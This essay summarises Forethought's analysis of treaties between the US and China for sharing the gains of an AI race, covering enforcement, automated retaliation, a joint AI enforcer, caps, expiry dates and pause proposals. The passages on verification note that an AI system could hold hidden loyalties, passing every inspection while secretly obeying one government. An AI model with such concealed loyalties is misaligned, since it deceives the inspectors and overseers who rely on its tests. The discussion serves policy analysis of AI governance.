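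Suppose a government in Forethought's model can sign a treaty for an equal split, but its rival may break the treaty and take everything. By a new calculation, a government with even odds of winning should still sign if it puts the chance of a breach below about 46%. The limit falls to about 14% for a government with an 80% chance of winning, and to about 3% for one with a 90% chance. A leader therefore needs much better enforcement than its rival does, or a larger share to make up for the risk.

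One approach is for the two countries to grow at the same pace. Each watches the other, and if one grows too fast, the other retaliates while the breach is still small. As in other repeated games, this works only if both care enough about the future and no single breach can be decisive. Each must also be able to monitor the other's resources and military capabilities. Satellites and inspectors made this possible for missiles, but Forethought warns that a country might develop the technology for a decisive strategic advantage in secret.

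The two sides could make a breakout harder by leaving themselves vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Each would leave the other some way to disable its most important systems. The arrangement could still fail if the leading side found a defence against retaliation, or advanced so quickly that its rival noticed too late. If both had agreed to freeze their AI research effort and one secretly kept increasing its effort 25-fold a year, it would have more than twice its rival's effort after three months.

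Negotiating in stages lowers the stakes. The first treaty might cover only resources that will be useful within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. Inspectors would have to check whether each side was complying with the current terms and whether either was building up strength for the next round. But the side in the lead could defeat this arrangement without breaking any rule by waiting for the term to end.

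Governments could also give up some of their own freedom to cheat. Each might delegate decisions to AI systems that would retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was a crude version of this, meant to launch nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. AI could match the response to the size of the breach. Each government could also install systems that would damage its own country if it broke the treaty.

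For this to work, a government would have to know how its rival's AI would behave in an unprecedented crisis and be sure that nobody could switch the AI off. Forethought admits that this could be difficult to verify. Verification would become harder as one side pulled ahead. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that hidden loyalties may be very hard to find when the developers are much more advanced than the inspectors, so the leading country could build a system that passed every test and still obeyed its own government.

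The most ambitious idea is a jointly built enforcer, an impartial, AI-controlled military force that would uphold the treaty. In the past, any force strong enough to police great powers would have been an irresistible target for capture. Forethought suggests that AI systems designed by both countries could, in principle, be tamper-proof and easy to check. Both would have to inspect the AI's design and training, and keep checking that the enforcer was stronger than either of them. The leading country could defeat the enforcer by becoming stronger than it, or by understanding the AI so much better than its partner that joint design became a formality.

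Countries can also make themselves dependent on each other. The early members of the European Union gradually merged functions such as trade policy, partly to make war between them less thinkable. Forethought cites a similar proposal by Goldstein and Salib for major powers to develop frontier AI jointly. Dependence is easier to observe than the intentions of an AI system. But it restrains the leading country only while that country needs what its partners provide, and advanced AI may be able to replace much of that.

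Forethought thinks some combination of these methods is more likely than not to be possible, though with considerable doubt. It also expects that officials may find the AI-based methods too strange and untested to trust. A treaty signed while the winner is still uncertain would have to rely on those methods before anyone had much experience with them.

### Fixing terms before people understand them

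The main objection to early agreements is that people would make very important and possibly permanent decisions before they were wise enough to do so. Some regret is harmless. People who insure a house that never burns down lose the premium, but they still made a reasonable choice. It is worse to discover that the reasoning was bad from the start. For example, someone might sell a claim to future resources because they can't imagine a use for them, and later think of many.

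Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. After an intelligence explosion, such mistakes could be even harder to undo, because people might no longer be able to earn money by working.

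Governments can also misjudge a deal. They may not know how their country's values will change, and they may rely on advice from AI systems they don't fully understand. But waiting does not necessarily prevent lock-in. If one country gains a decisive strategic advantage in the meantime, it can make the permanent decisions alone, and it may be no wiser than the two governments would have been.

The simplest safeguard that could limit the damage is a cap on what anyone can promise, for example 10% of their eventual share of future resources. A cap would also keep a treaty acceptable to a leader for longer. In Forethought's model, a leader would agree that the winner should hand over 10% of the total until the leader was about 98% sure of winning, compared with 92% for an equal split. The loser would get much less than under an equal split, but still far more than without a deal.

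Another safeguard is to let somebody cancel a bad agreement. Courts already cancel contracts that people signed under duress or because of certain mistakes, but they don't cancel a contract just because signing it was poor judgement. Forethought suggests broader grounds: the parties could agree to let a future AI model decide whether the deal was unwise given what they could have known when they signed it. This might work for two people who trust the judge. Between great powers, it would give the winner a lawful way out, because the winner would have a strong incentive to claim it had misunderstood the terms and might have enough influence to choose the judge.

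Expiry dates prevent a mistake from becoming permanent, but they reopen the bargaining once the parties know who is ahead. Suppose the US and China have even odds and agree to an equal split, and the treaty expires when one of them has reached a 99% chance of winning. If they then sign a new treaty that gives each side the least it would accept plus half of what remains, the leader gets about 9,560 of the 10,000 units and its rival gets about 440.

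In a new calculation, a government that doesn't know whether it will be the stronger or weaker side at renewal values an expiring treaty as much as a guaranteed 2,050 units. Racing is worth 100 units to it, and a permanent equal split would give it 5,000. If the treaty expires only after one side has won outright, the winner has no reason to sign another, so the treaty is worth no more than the race. Competition for the stronger position at renewal could also destroy the treaty before it expires.

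A review date would be less dangerous than an expiry date if the old terms stayed in force until both sides agreed to change them. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, did not lapse at its review date. Under such an arrangement, the loser of the race could keep the old terms by refusing to change them, provided that enforcement still worked.

### Building one system together, or none for now

Some readers of Forethought's proposal thought the two governments should aim for a different kind of deal. OscarD suggested training a joint superintelligence on moral texts from both traditions, and thinks this would be more valuable than dividing resources and not much less realistic. It would also handle enforcement, because the two powers might have to build such an AI anyway to police any other treaty.

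If the US and China shared a single system, neither could win the race alone. But both would lose if the system turned out to be unsafe, and each would have a strong reason to influence its design. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that one centralised project within a country would create a single point of failure and make hidden loyalties harder to detect. A joint project could have the same problems, though each country's inspectors would at least have good reason to be suspicious. The countries would also lose the chance to compare two systems, which is one of Forethought's reasons for wanting a treaty.

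Another reader replied that governments willing to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe, and could decide later what it should do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind. A coalition led by the US and China would limit AI training and track chips to verify compliance, possibly for decades. The proposal accepts that the US would give up its technological lead and that inspections might reveal sensitive information.

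*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty to halt development, proposes an international body to monitor AI. It considers sanctions against countries that break the rules, or even destroying their infrastructure. It acknowledges that inspectors may struggle to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends binding the contenders temporarily, under a proposal called Plan A. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They use the time to make AI safe and to spread its power widely, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview about the scenario. The economy still roughly doubles every year.

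Plan A would address shared danger by slowing the race, and the spread of power would partly protect whoever would otherwise have lost. But the two governments would have to stay willing to wait. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can help detect a violation but cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Plan A would also need to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power, and many of the systems for checking this do not exist yet.

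A delay could reduce the conflict between signing early and understanding the terms, because governments would have years to study a resource-sharing treaty while the outcome of the race remained uncertain. This would work only if the delay also kept either side from pulling ahead. A country that used those years to build more chip factories and power stations could still enter the final negotiations as the clear favourite.
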